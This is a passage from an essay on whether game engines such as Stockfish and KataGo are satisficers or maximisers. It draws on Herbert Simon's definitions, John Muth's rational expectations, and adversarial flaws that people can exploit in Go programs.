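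After AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky described a "Kasparov Window", in which a machine is partly superhuman but still has flaws that a person can learn to exploit. He wrote that this window might be wider than he had thought, and he expected clearer evidence within a few years from Go programs without such bugs. Later programs were far stronger than AlphaGo but still had flaws that people could exploit.

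In the comments on the Arbital page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none. The reply defended the concept partly by arguing that a program that isn't efficient at chess can't be superhuman at it. KataGo is a counterexample to the same kind of argument about Go. It beats professionals in ordinary play, and they use it to analyse their games, yet it isn't efficient even relative to an amateur who knows about rings.

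The third objection is therefore reasonable if people can't find an engine's errors, since those errors would then make little practical difference to human opponents. But playing strength alone doesn't show that people can't find them.

### The same rule under two names

Whether Stockfish counts as a satisficer depends mostly on the definition. People who agree on how its code works can still disagree about the label if one uses the 1955 stopping rule and the other uses the 1978 definition. Calling it a maximiser of estimated value over the moves it considers is clearer than calling it just a "satisficer" or a "maximiser".

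Simon and John Muth, a colleague on the factory problem, had already described the same calculation in opposite ways. Muth took the rule for quadratic costs as a model of fully rational behaviour, while Simon regarded it as a satisficing simplification. The rule helped inspire rational expectations, a theory in which people's forecasts match those of the correct economic model. But the disagreement also involved a question of fact, since the rule maximises profit only if the costs really are quadratic, as Muth acknowledged.

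Simon noted that defenders of classical economics never claimed that people carry out all the theory's calculations, only that they behave as if they had. An engine doesn't calculate the whole game either, but we can ask whether it plays as if it had, that is, how often the move it rates best is also a best move in the game. Tablebases and trained adversaries can test this. Top chess engines come close to playing this way in ordinary games, but KataGo's failures against the cyclic attack rule it out for Go as a whole.

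The engines can support Simon's claim that strong play doesn't need full optimisation, but this doesn't confirm his account of how people play chess. A program can search selectively and still choose what to examine very differently from a grandmaster. *Human and Machine Learning* (2018) argues that most current learning algorithms can't explain how people learn, however well they perform, and contrasts them with Simon's interest in the procedures that people use.
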